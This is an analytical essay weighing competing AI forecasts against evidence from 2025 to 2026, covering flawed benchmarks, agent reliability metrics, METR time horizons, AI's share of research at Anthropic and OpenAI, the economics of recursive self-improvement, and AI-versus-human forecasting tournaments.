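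SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test, checks models' fixes automatically. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026 after an audit described in The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct fixes. They also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

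The audit implies that the tests for about 82 of the 500 problems can reject a correct answer. A programmer who fixed every bug correctly might score as low as 84%, and a model could score higher by remembering the expected fixes. Under the joint essay's definition, that model would have saturated the benchmark, because the same faulty tests grade the human. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% for mid-2025, which is in the range where a higher score may not mean better programming.

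Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by specialists in many fields, has a similar weakness. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, estimated in July 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers. Also, nobody is an expert in every subject the exam covers, so the forecast compares AI with a different specialist on each question, and a model's overall percentage can't settle that comparison.

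The saturation forecast can't be tested yet because its dates are 2027 and 2028, but the ARC-AGI scores suggest that it was not too bold. Both camps signed the forecast, so the scores do little to favor either one. Narayanan and Kapoor also think these benchmarks have "poor construct validity", meaning they don't measure what their names suggest, so a perfect score would not change their forecast about jobs.

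### Why 95% per step is not enough

Agents work in steps, and a mistake at one step can ruin the whole task. Suppose booking a flight takes 20 steps, such as choosing the dates, picking a fare, entering the passenger's name and paying. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, it has about a 36% chance (0.95^20) of getting every step right.

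| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

The weak assumption is that agents never correct their mistakes. If the same agent noticed and fixed four out of five of its errors, only 1% of steps would still contain an error, and it would finish the booking 82% of the time with the same initial error rate per step.

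In an April 2025 debate with Narayanan, Cotra said she suspected that AI lacked one or two abilities, such as noticing its own errors and learning from few examples, and that reliability might follow once those reached human level. Narayanan replied that he thought a long process was most likely but "not logically required".

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on 70% of its tasks and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task. A company could use the first kind of agent for the tasks it can do, but the second kind is close to useless without supervision. Narayanan said in his July 2026 keynote that none of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguished the two.

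In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure the difference between agents' benchmark scores and their reliability. They drew on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance, and defined twelve metrics across four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Over repeated attempts at the same task: whether the result is the same, whether the agent takes the same kinds of action, whether it takes them in the same order, and how much the cost varies |
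| Robustness | How much accuracy the agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change and when the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it is right, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The first consistency metric shows how they separate reliability from accuracy:

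outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of successful attempts at a task. A task scores 1 if the agent completes it in all five attempts, 0.36 if it completes it in four, and only 0.04 if it completes it in three. An agent that always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest has 60% accuracy and a consistency of 1. An agent that completes every task in three out of five attempts has the same accuracy but a consistency of 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the metric means little without accuracy.

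Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score. They leave out safety because an average would hide rare disasters, as when an agent behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

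Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword the tasks the way people type, with abbreviations and typos. They made tool calls fail at random with a probability of 20% and changed the format of dates and data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose sharply over those two years, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points, according to Narayanan's keynote. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended. Models from all three companies followed a similar pattern. In the February version of the study, which covered 14 models, outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%.

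Most agents recovered well from server errors and timeouts, but some did much worse when a user reworded a request. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better than older ones at identifying which of their own answers were wrong, which a user needs to know before trusting an answer. Larger models were sometimes less consistent than small ones, perhaps because they can do a task in more ways. Rule violations became rarer, and the most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

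An Air Canada case shows why an agent's confidence matters. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a discount for travel to a family funeral after the trip, which was against the airline's policy. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the chatbot's answer gave no sign of doubt, and that the chatbot had no way to pass the question to somebody who knew the policy.

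### How much weight the reliability study can bear

The evidence is narrow for a claim about AI agents in general. One of the two benchmarks has only 26 usable tasks, and the researchers used one standard set-up for each benchmark instead of specialised agent software such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Another AI model judged the safety violations. The choice of metrics is also partly subjective. Two of the researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor, had publicly predicted the result, although Rabanser and colleagues say they chose the metrics before running the experiments so that their expectations would not influence the choice.

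The reliability score can also mislead readers about how often agents fail. The researchers designed it so that better accuracy does not automatically raise it. Agents can therefore fail far less often while the score barely changes. A nearly flat score means that the remaining failures are still hard to predict. This matters most for agents that work alone, since a person who checks the output can catch an unpredictable mistake as easily as a predictable one.

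Khanal (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studies ten models on long tasks and also argues that evaluations should treat reliability as a main dimension alongside capability. "Pass@1" refers to the usual practice of scoring a single attempt.

### The distance between a 50% and an 80% time horizon

METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, show the same gap. The early Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about three hours at 80%, so a user who wants the higher success rate has to give it much shorter tasks.

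METR fits a curve on which the odds of success fall by the same factor with each doubling of task length. Here the odds fall from 4 to 1 for three-hour tasks to even for 16-hour tasks. Extending the curve gives a rough idea of how short tasks would have to be to meet a higher standard of reliability.

| Success rate | Length of task, in skilled-human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours |
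| 95% | About 30 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |
| 99.9% | About 16 seconds |

Only the first two rows are METR's estimates. The others are too far from the data to be taken literally, and because 16 hours is a lower bound, the curve would make them even shorter. But they show how the same model can do two days of skilled work on a good attempt and still be risky to use for a five-minute task that has to go right.

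METR published a new suite with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks of about one working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure probably refers to a 50% success rate.

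The new suite also includes tasks that need judgement, and models did much worse on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer checks the answers, but they have no such check for research ideas. Kapoor called the new tasks a welcome change and said the result didn't surprise him.

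### Tests closer to a whole job

Some researchers have tried to avoid these problems by testing agents on paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues published in October 2025, consists of 240 freelance projects in areas such as design, architecture and data analysis. Human professionals had already completed each project, typically in about 11 hours. Evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best agent in the first round, Manus, passed on 2.5% of the projects, a score best read as a starting point because it describes the agents of autumn 2025.

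OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can operate a computer. In June 2026, the share of tasks completed in full was 20.6%. An agent that does most of a task but gets the last part wrong receives no credit, which is harsh but close to how a customer would see a booking with the wrong date.

The most realistic tests come from CRUX, a project that Narayanan and Kapoor introduced with many co-authors in April 2026 to evaluate AI on "long, messy tasks", which they call open-world evaluations. Researchers from several universities, some companies and Britain's AI Security Institute take part. In the first evaluation, agents had to build an app and upload it to Apple's App Store, which meant dealing with a real company's systems as well as writing code. In May, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and others used a claim that Google's agents had built an operating system for $916 to argue for independent evaluation.

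Open-world tests reveal problems that benchmarks miss, but each test takes so much time and money that researchers can't easily repeat it. Getting an app into the store once would show that an agent can do it, but would be little evidence of reliability by the standard of Rabanser and colleagues, who measure it over five attempts at every task.

### If failures keep falling this fast

Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff can accept all of this and reply that error rates on long tasks are falling quickly. The longest 80% horizon doubled in the spring of 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months, about as fast as the 50% horizon.

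The curve used above converts time horizons into failure rates. Mythos Preview fails on 20% of three-hour tasks. If horizons keep doubling every four months and the curve keeps its shape, the best model would fail on about 4% of such tasks a year later and under 1% after two years. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate would take about 16 months, so the best model would reach 99.9% success around the middle of 2029.

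Rabanser and colleagues considered a similar argument. They reject a straight-line extrapolation of their own reliability trend, which would make agents completely reliable in three years, because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. The METR curve already has this property, so here the camps disagree about the speed of progress rather than the shape of the curve. For high-stakes autonomous work, Rabanser and colleagues think agents need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being an issue, and they don't think agents based on language models are on track for that. On the extrapolated curve, agents would reach even 99.999% on a three-hour task in early 2032.

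The extrapolation covers tasks with answers that a computer can check, which is where AI has improved most. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI is improving much more slowly at real work. He reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* implied. He thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because those are easy to score.

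His data may understate progress a little, because staff tend to give better agents harder work, so the success rate can stay flat while the agents improve. Even so, real tasks are closer than benchmark tasks to what both camps are forecasting, and a large gap on them supports Narayanan and Kapoor's side of the argument. But reliability would take decades only if agents improved much more slowly than METR's rate, and four months of data from one company cannot establish that.

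### Has any assistant passed Narayanan's test?

The assistant Narayanan described to Cotra had to arrive by the end of 2026 and handle emails and flight bookings well enough for him to want it. Companies were working on parts of this by the end of 2025. Expedia, Google, Kayak and Priceline were testing or introducing tools that reserve travel for the user, according to Castro-Root (2025), in *What is agentic AI, and would you book a flight?*

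Kayak's AI Mode, launched that October, had only limited abilities as an agent. It let users book with some suppliers, including Alaska Airlines, without leaving Kayak's site. Travel Weekly's *Agentic AI turns searches to sales* quotes the company as saying that the product had "some agentic capabilities" and was a step towards software that can book, change and manage travel. Because AI Mode connects to particular suppliers, it avoids the hard part, which is navigating any website.

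In July 2026 Narayanan still saw no general solution. He said in his keynote that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, being automated and being usable where the stakes are high. An assistant that books flights and sends emails without supervision needs at least a modest amount of all three, since a wrong ticket costs money and a wrong email can't be taken back. Cotra's August scoring also gives reason for doubt, since she found it unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. On this evidence, no product had met the test by late November 2026, with about a month of the period left.

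Coding agents are the obvious candidates to meet Narayanan's looser condition, under which one application would be enough. People use them heavily, but a programmer usually reviews the code before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this review allowed coding tools to spread despite imperfect reliability. Agents that depend on it work around the reliability barrier without removing it. They would meet the looser condition if companies began releasing their code without a person reading it and the code proved reliable.

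The lack of a working assistant for everyday errands is weak evidence for either camp over the other, because *AI 2027* also predicted that such agents would struggle to find users in 2025. A working assistant would have been strong evidence against Narayanan's view.

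## AI's use inside AI companies

The fast-takeoff view depends on AI systems that are good at AI research and on AI companies that use them immediately, not on an assistant that can book flights. In their reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Alexander and his co-writers at the AI Futures Project call the automation of AI research "our key point of disagreement" and complain that "AI as Normal Technology" treats it as a side issue.

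Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think little stops an AI company from using its newest model. They also expect superintelligence, once a company has it, to remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. If they are right, slow adoption by hospitals and banks would delay AI's wider effects much less than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that AI companies will be slow to use their own products. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan argued that even a company that achieved recursive self-improvement could not remove the barriers to AI's wider effects by working in a lab, because those barriers lie outside the models.

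Narayanan also doubts that early self-improvement would make AI creative. People seem to build ideas from a few basic units of meaning and improve their mental picture of a problem as they work on it. He hypothesizes that today's models cannot do this. He expects AI to do more of the work of building AI systems, while people spend more of their time evaluating them and deciding what to build.

The AI Futures Project could reply that a few thousand people with good judgement might be enough to direct a very large number of agents, in which case research could speed up a lot without AI becoming creative.

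### Work at Anthropic in early 2026

In a May 2026 lecture at Oxford, published as *Import AI 458* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described how some of his colleagues' work had changed while he was on paternity leave. His leave began in November 2025. When he returned in late February, after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they had stopped writing code and spent their time giving tasks to agents, managing them and checking the results. In one experiment on alignment research, a single person set the initial directions for nine agents, which then did the research.

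Clark says Anthropic now feels more like a company of 40,000 people than one of 4,000. He also says the company is putting more effort into testing Claude's code and tracking what its agents do, and that people often slow the agents down.

Both camps can find support in this account. Agents changed some people's jobs within about three months, so diffusion inside an AI company can be very fast. The remaining work was deciding and checking, as Narayanan had predicted for software engineers. The camps disagree about whether people will still do that work in a few years. Clark expects AI systems to be able to design their own successors by December 2028.

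### What the companies measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several figures on how much of their own work AI does.

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code written by Claude | Share of the code merged, or accepted, into the company's software | Under 5% before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic: code per engineer | Lines merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
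| Anthropic: research that Claude "leads" | AI research and development that Claude carries out under human supervision | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August 2026 |
| OpenAI: computing power for coding agents | Share of research computing power that runs them inside the company | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
| OpenAI: "automated research intern" | A system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached this |

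The code figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Clark. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the starting share as under 5%.

Anthropic published the 26% figure for research in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, and noted that its own models had rated the work. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, work counts towards the 26% if people supervised only its general direction. InfoCom gives a figure of 1% for March, which means the share rose 25 percentage points in five months.

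OpenAI's hundredfold rise is hard to interpret without a starting level, because it could be from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The company both defined and graded its "intern" milestone. In *Research acceleration*, the post announcing the milestone, OpenAI wrote that "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that a person had still needed to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison remarked that recursive self-improvement seemed to be OpenAI's new AGI.

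No outsider has checked any of the figures in the table. The companies have reason to exaggerate, since investors and recruits like fast progress, but also reason to be careful, since evidence that AI is building itself makes regulation more likely.

### Why a share of code is not a speedup

Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work at a company and does it ten times as fast. The other 20% takes as long as before, so the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28% of what it was. The whole job is about 3.6 times as fast, and people's remaining tasks, which used to take a fifth of the time, now take 71% of it. Even if AI did its share instantly, the job would be only five times as fast.

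Claude's 80% is also a share of code, not of all work. If coding is only a third of the job at Anthropic, as Narayanan estimates for software engineers, 80% of the code is about 27% of the work, and writing that code ten times faster makes the whole job only 1.3 times as fast. Similarly, if the 26% of research that Claude leads took no time, and people would otherwise have done it, research would be about 1.35 times as fast.

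AI may also be doing the easiest part of AI research. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. In an invented orchard, 80 apples hang low and take a minute each to pick, and 20 hang high and take five minutes each. A robot that picks all the low apples does 80% of the picking. But people still need 100 minutes to pick the high ones, down from 180 for the whole orchard, so the harvest is only 1.8 times as fast.

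Claude's share of code can also rise because the total has grown. If an engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, people still write up to 1.6 times as much as one engineer did in 2024. Most of Claude's code would then add to what people were already writing. Some of it may be valuable experiments that nobody had time for, and some may be code that nobody needed. Outside AI companies, software releases rose much less than coding activity, which suggests that unneeded code is common.

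### How strong the feedback loop would have to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study when AI's help with AI research would keep speeding that research up. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for very different things. Two of them explain in a note for METR (2026) that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, while Favaro and Clark reserve it for AI that improves itself with no human help. Cunningham and colleagues instead study "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without the company adding people or computing power.

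In their main model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return on research effort × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on more than 40 benchmarks. They estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

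The threshold is based on how algorithms have improved so far. Each year, companies have roughly tripled their research effort, and the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen by about two-thirds. The economists estimate that this improvement adds about seven points to the index. If each point made research 15% more productive, seven points would nearly triple the research effort, and AI would supply the increase that companies now get by hiring people and buying chips.

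Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the productivity gain has recently been about 9% a point, compounded. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A gain of 15% a point would have required them to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop does not sustain itself yet, but that it seems to be strengthening.

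This conclusion depends heavily on its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely too high. At 1.4 times, the low end of a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is only 2% a point. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of development. If research effort still triples each year, that estimate lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which a fourfold productivity gain would meet. Research effort has probably grown faster in 2026, which would raise the threshold again. In their note for METR, the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

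The loop could also weaken before it takes off. Epoch AI estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI researchers need experiments as much as people do, a million of them would have to share the same chips. AI might also improve only some parts of model training. Cunningham and colleagues expect that to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve limit it.

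They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop requires only narrow ones, so AI research could accelerate while most work changed slowly. This is close to what Narayanan expects. But the economists add that a narrow system might discover, for example, a way for AI to learn from very little data while people are using it. That could turn narrow progress into broad progress and weaken his argument that AI must learn from slow experience in the outside world.

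### Evidence against a takeoff so far

In September 2026 Naam argued that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he read OpenAI's data as showing that AI could still automate only short pieces of research. Each further step also needed more computing power and money, and he saw no sign that progress was accelerating. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same. His estimate differs from that of Cunningham and colleagues by about as much as one would expect from different views on how much AI helps researchers. For example, the 2% gain calculated above makes the loop about seven times too weak to sustain itself.

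The most direct test of AI's research ability comes from a project that Narayanan described in his keynote. The researchers give agents a few thousand dollars and a machine learning problem from a paper that hasn't been published yet, so the agents can't find the answer online. The people who wrote the paper, who have thought about the problem for months, judge what the agents produce.

Kirgis and colleagues reported the first two cases in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the problems gave a similar result. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay on the findings, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

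The "yet" in the title matters because the evidence comes from two problems, and the judges may have favoured their own approaches. The researchers also chose open-ended problems to test judgement, where they expected AI to be weak. The result still helps explain the companies' figures. Agents that can do all the engineering but can't produce an acceptable paper could write most of a company's code and lead a quarter of its research work, while people still decided what the work was for.

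Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, but Leighton Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company has since acknowledged its current pace could be twice that of 2024 and 2025. Woodhouse thinks this largely meets Anthropic's own definition of recursive self-improvement. It does not meet Favaro and Clark's definition, because people still do much of the work.

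### What METR found inside Anthropic

The closest thing to an outside check is the METR report that led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts in November 2026. In it, METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, which began in late 2025. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR used Anthropic's internal capability index and unpublished company data. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

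If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI has sped up the company's progress by a factor of about 1.8. This is compatible with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. If the tasks they now do four times as fast used to take about 60% of research time, and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be about 1.8 times as fast.

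The speedup counts against Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration, although he wrote before the report came out. His argument about diminishing returns still stands, and the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a similar one. According to Noahpinion's summary, they found that AI progress has accelerated but each unit costs more than the last. A company that doubles its pace by spending far more has not shown it could keep that pace without the extra money.

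Public evidence also shows less acceleration. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 a year that Epoch AI reports since September 2024. Anthropic may be speeding up while the industry is not, or its internal index may give more weight to the tasks on which AI is improving fastest. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing that index.

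Some people who expect a fast takeoff have drawn much stronger conclusions from the METR report. Thezvi reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, responded by predicting very rapid progress and a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Thezvi also thinks many people who changed their forecasts should have done so months earlier, because the companies had already described their pace. On that view, METR's report mainly made existing claims more credible.

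### How the companies and Hinton's group reply

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". That is true if the term covers any contribution by AI to AI research, but not if it means AI that improves itself with no human help, so his statement and Narayanan's scepticism can both be correct. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went quickly from failing at arithmetic to solving famous problems by working very persistently on easy openings. If he is right, the two failures in the test by Kirgis and colleagues may soon be out of date.

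Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed recursive self-improvement in his essay *An Alien Mind*. He also signed a September 2026 paper on the subject with Geoffrey Hinton, Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and others, all in a personal capacity. According to InfoCom, they accept much of the sceptics' argument, agreeing that limited hardware, the difficulty of automating the last parts of research, and diminishing returns could all slow or prevent an "intelligence explosion".

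They still think the possibility is serious, because companies can run many copies of an AI system at once. Only a few thousand people now develop the most advanced models, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. Years of progress might then take months, leaving governments little time to react. They ask companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing, how they divide their research spending, and how much they use AI in high-stakes research decisions.

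### Grading the forecast of gradual automation

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI development would see "a gradual increase in the role of automation" rather than a single discontinuous moment has **held so far**. Nobody has shown that AI has begun to improve itself without people, and OpenAI says people still direct its research. But the rise from 1% to 26% in five months is gradual only in a loose sense, and Anthropic has published too few figures for outsiders to tell whether it was smooth or came mostly with one new model.

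The grade doesn't support one camp over the other, because both expected a continuous rise. The AI Futures Project compared its forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski down. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, also thinks automated AI research is unlikely to arrive all at once, although he expects companies to have the equivalent of hundreds of thousands of workers within a few years.

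A rising share of automated work can't settle the disagreement, and neither can rapid progress. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why, using a number like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

reproduction number = share of AI's gains that reach the next system × effect of those gains on research ÷ rate at which research gets harder

If this number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. A company that spends enough can make very fast progress even when the number is below 1, and a self-amplifying loop can at first look like ordinary growth. The extra gains can grow by at most this factor in each cycle, however much research a company does, so the time it takes to build a new model limits the speed of a takeoff.

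Measuring one company may not be enough either. Suppose two similar companies each have a number of 0.7 from their own research, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through shared tools, published ideas or staff who change jobs. Neither has a self-amplifying loop alone, but together they do, because their combined number is 1.1.

The most useful measurement would be how much each new model adds to research productivity when staff numbers and computing power stay the same. A company could randomly assign teams to the newest model or the previous one, give them equal computing budgets, compare their progress on real research, and repeat the trial with each release. Cunningham and colleagues ask for trials of this kind. If the gain stays below about 15% for each point on the index, or whatever threshold better data supports, automation is speeding up research but not sustaining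 itself. If the gain stays above the threshold for several releases, automation is sustaining itself, as the fast-takeoff view requires.

The companies could also publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, which would help estimate the threshold. As an easier first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be impressions, which can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial of coding tools showed.

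## Forecasting, persuasion and scientific discovery

Most of the normal-technology view would still hold if very capable AI arrived, but two of its predictions would not. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They think forecasting, unlike chess, involves calculations simple enough that trained people using ordinary software are already close to the limit of accuracy.

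Alexander's evolutionary objection did not really address this argument, but the AI Futures Project also made a better objection from history. In 1980, an observer would have thought professional pundits marked the limit of human forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then began measuring forecasters and identified the superforecasters, so the limit would have looked like a single superforecaster by 2010 and a team of them by 2020. The project concedes that forecasting is more likely than most fields to be near some maximum, but sees no reason why that maximum should be exactly the current human level.

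The history is a good reason to distrust claims that people have reached the ceiling. But the gains on that list came from better selection, pooling and tools, all of which Narayanan and Kapoor count as human improvements. Their prediction depends on whether AI can get ahead of people who are also improving, and several tests now provide evidence on that.

### ForecastBench and its 2024 humans

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems for the probabilities of events that have not happened yet. Epoch AI notes that the answers therefore cannot be in any model's training data. Software generates the "dataset" questions from series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The "market" questions come from prediction platforms and more often concern one-off events.

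A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence from the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that in October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. The gap was already fairly small, since those scores correspond to being right about 89% and 91% of the time for a well-calibrated forecaster who is equally sure of every answer.

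Predictions of when AI would match top forecasters varied widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. The institute itself extrapolated that parity would come in about November 2026. It announced likely parity in July, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

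The leading system, from the start-up Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and combines the forecasts of several models. Superforecasters still scored slightly better, but if the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a lead at least that large about 41% of the time. The figure was around 15% for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, which is slightly stronger evidence of a human lead. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

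Good Judgment, which has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed that AI had even reached parity with human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone with little chance to update. Teams that discuss their forecasts do better, and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. A reader of its earlier post had complained that the benchmark was biased toward the humans, because it compares a single model with the median of many people's forecasts, and a median usually beats most of the forecasts that go into it.

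The questions are a bigger problem for grading claims about geopolitics. Good Judgment found that the market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters also see the current market price, and in an earlier round GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that none of 527 entrants had reliably beaten the price by 11 August 2026. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. That result would make sense if forecasting were near its limit, but also if everyone relied on the same price.

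### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has a cleaner comparison. In each round of its FutureEval tournaments, ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions as the bots, and the organisers hide the professionals' answers so that no bot can copy them. They then combine the professionals into one forecast and the ten best bots into another. On a yes-or-no question the score is:

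head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

A score of zero means the bots and the professionals were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The third column of the table gives a rough equivalent for each score: the probability the professionals would have put on the actual outcome when the bots put 50% on it.

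| Round | Bots' average score | Professionals' probability if bots gave 50% | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 56% | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 55% | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 60% | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | 61% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 50.6% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 50.1% | No |

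In February, Metaculus (2026) published projections in which AI would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By spring, the bots had almost closed the gap with the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the latest available result, for the summer, on 1 December.

It is hard to tell whether they now do better, because there are so few questions. The spring comparison used 99, and the 95% interval for the difference in scores ran from −4.87 to 2.37. Results vary so much between questions that it would take roughly 1,300 of them, or thirteen tournaments of the same size, to distinguish a one-point lead for either side clearly from luck. At three tournaments a year, that is more than four years.

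Individual human forecasters still have some advantage over the bots. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. The bots also did better on numeric questions than on multiple-choice ones in the spring, though Metaculus warns against reading much into such small samples.

These questions are not mainly geopolitical either. Metaculus lists seventeen categories, and only three of them, politics, geopolitics and elections, cover the subject of the prediction. The others include sport, cryptocurrencies and space. If the 99 shared questions were spread evenly across the categories, only about 17 would fall in those three, far too few to grade the prediction on them alone.

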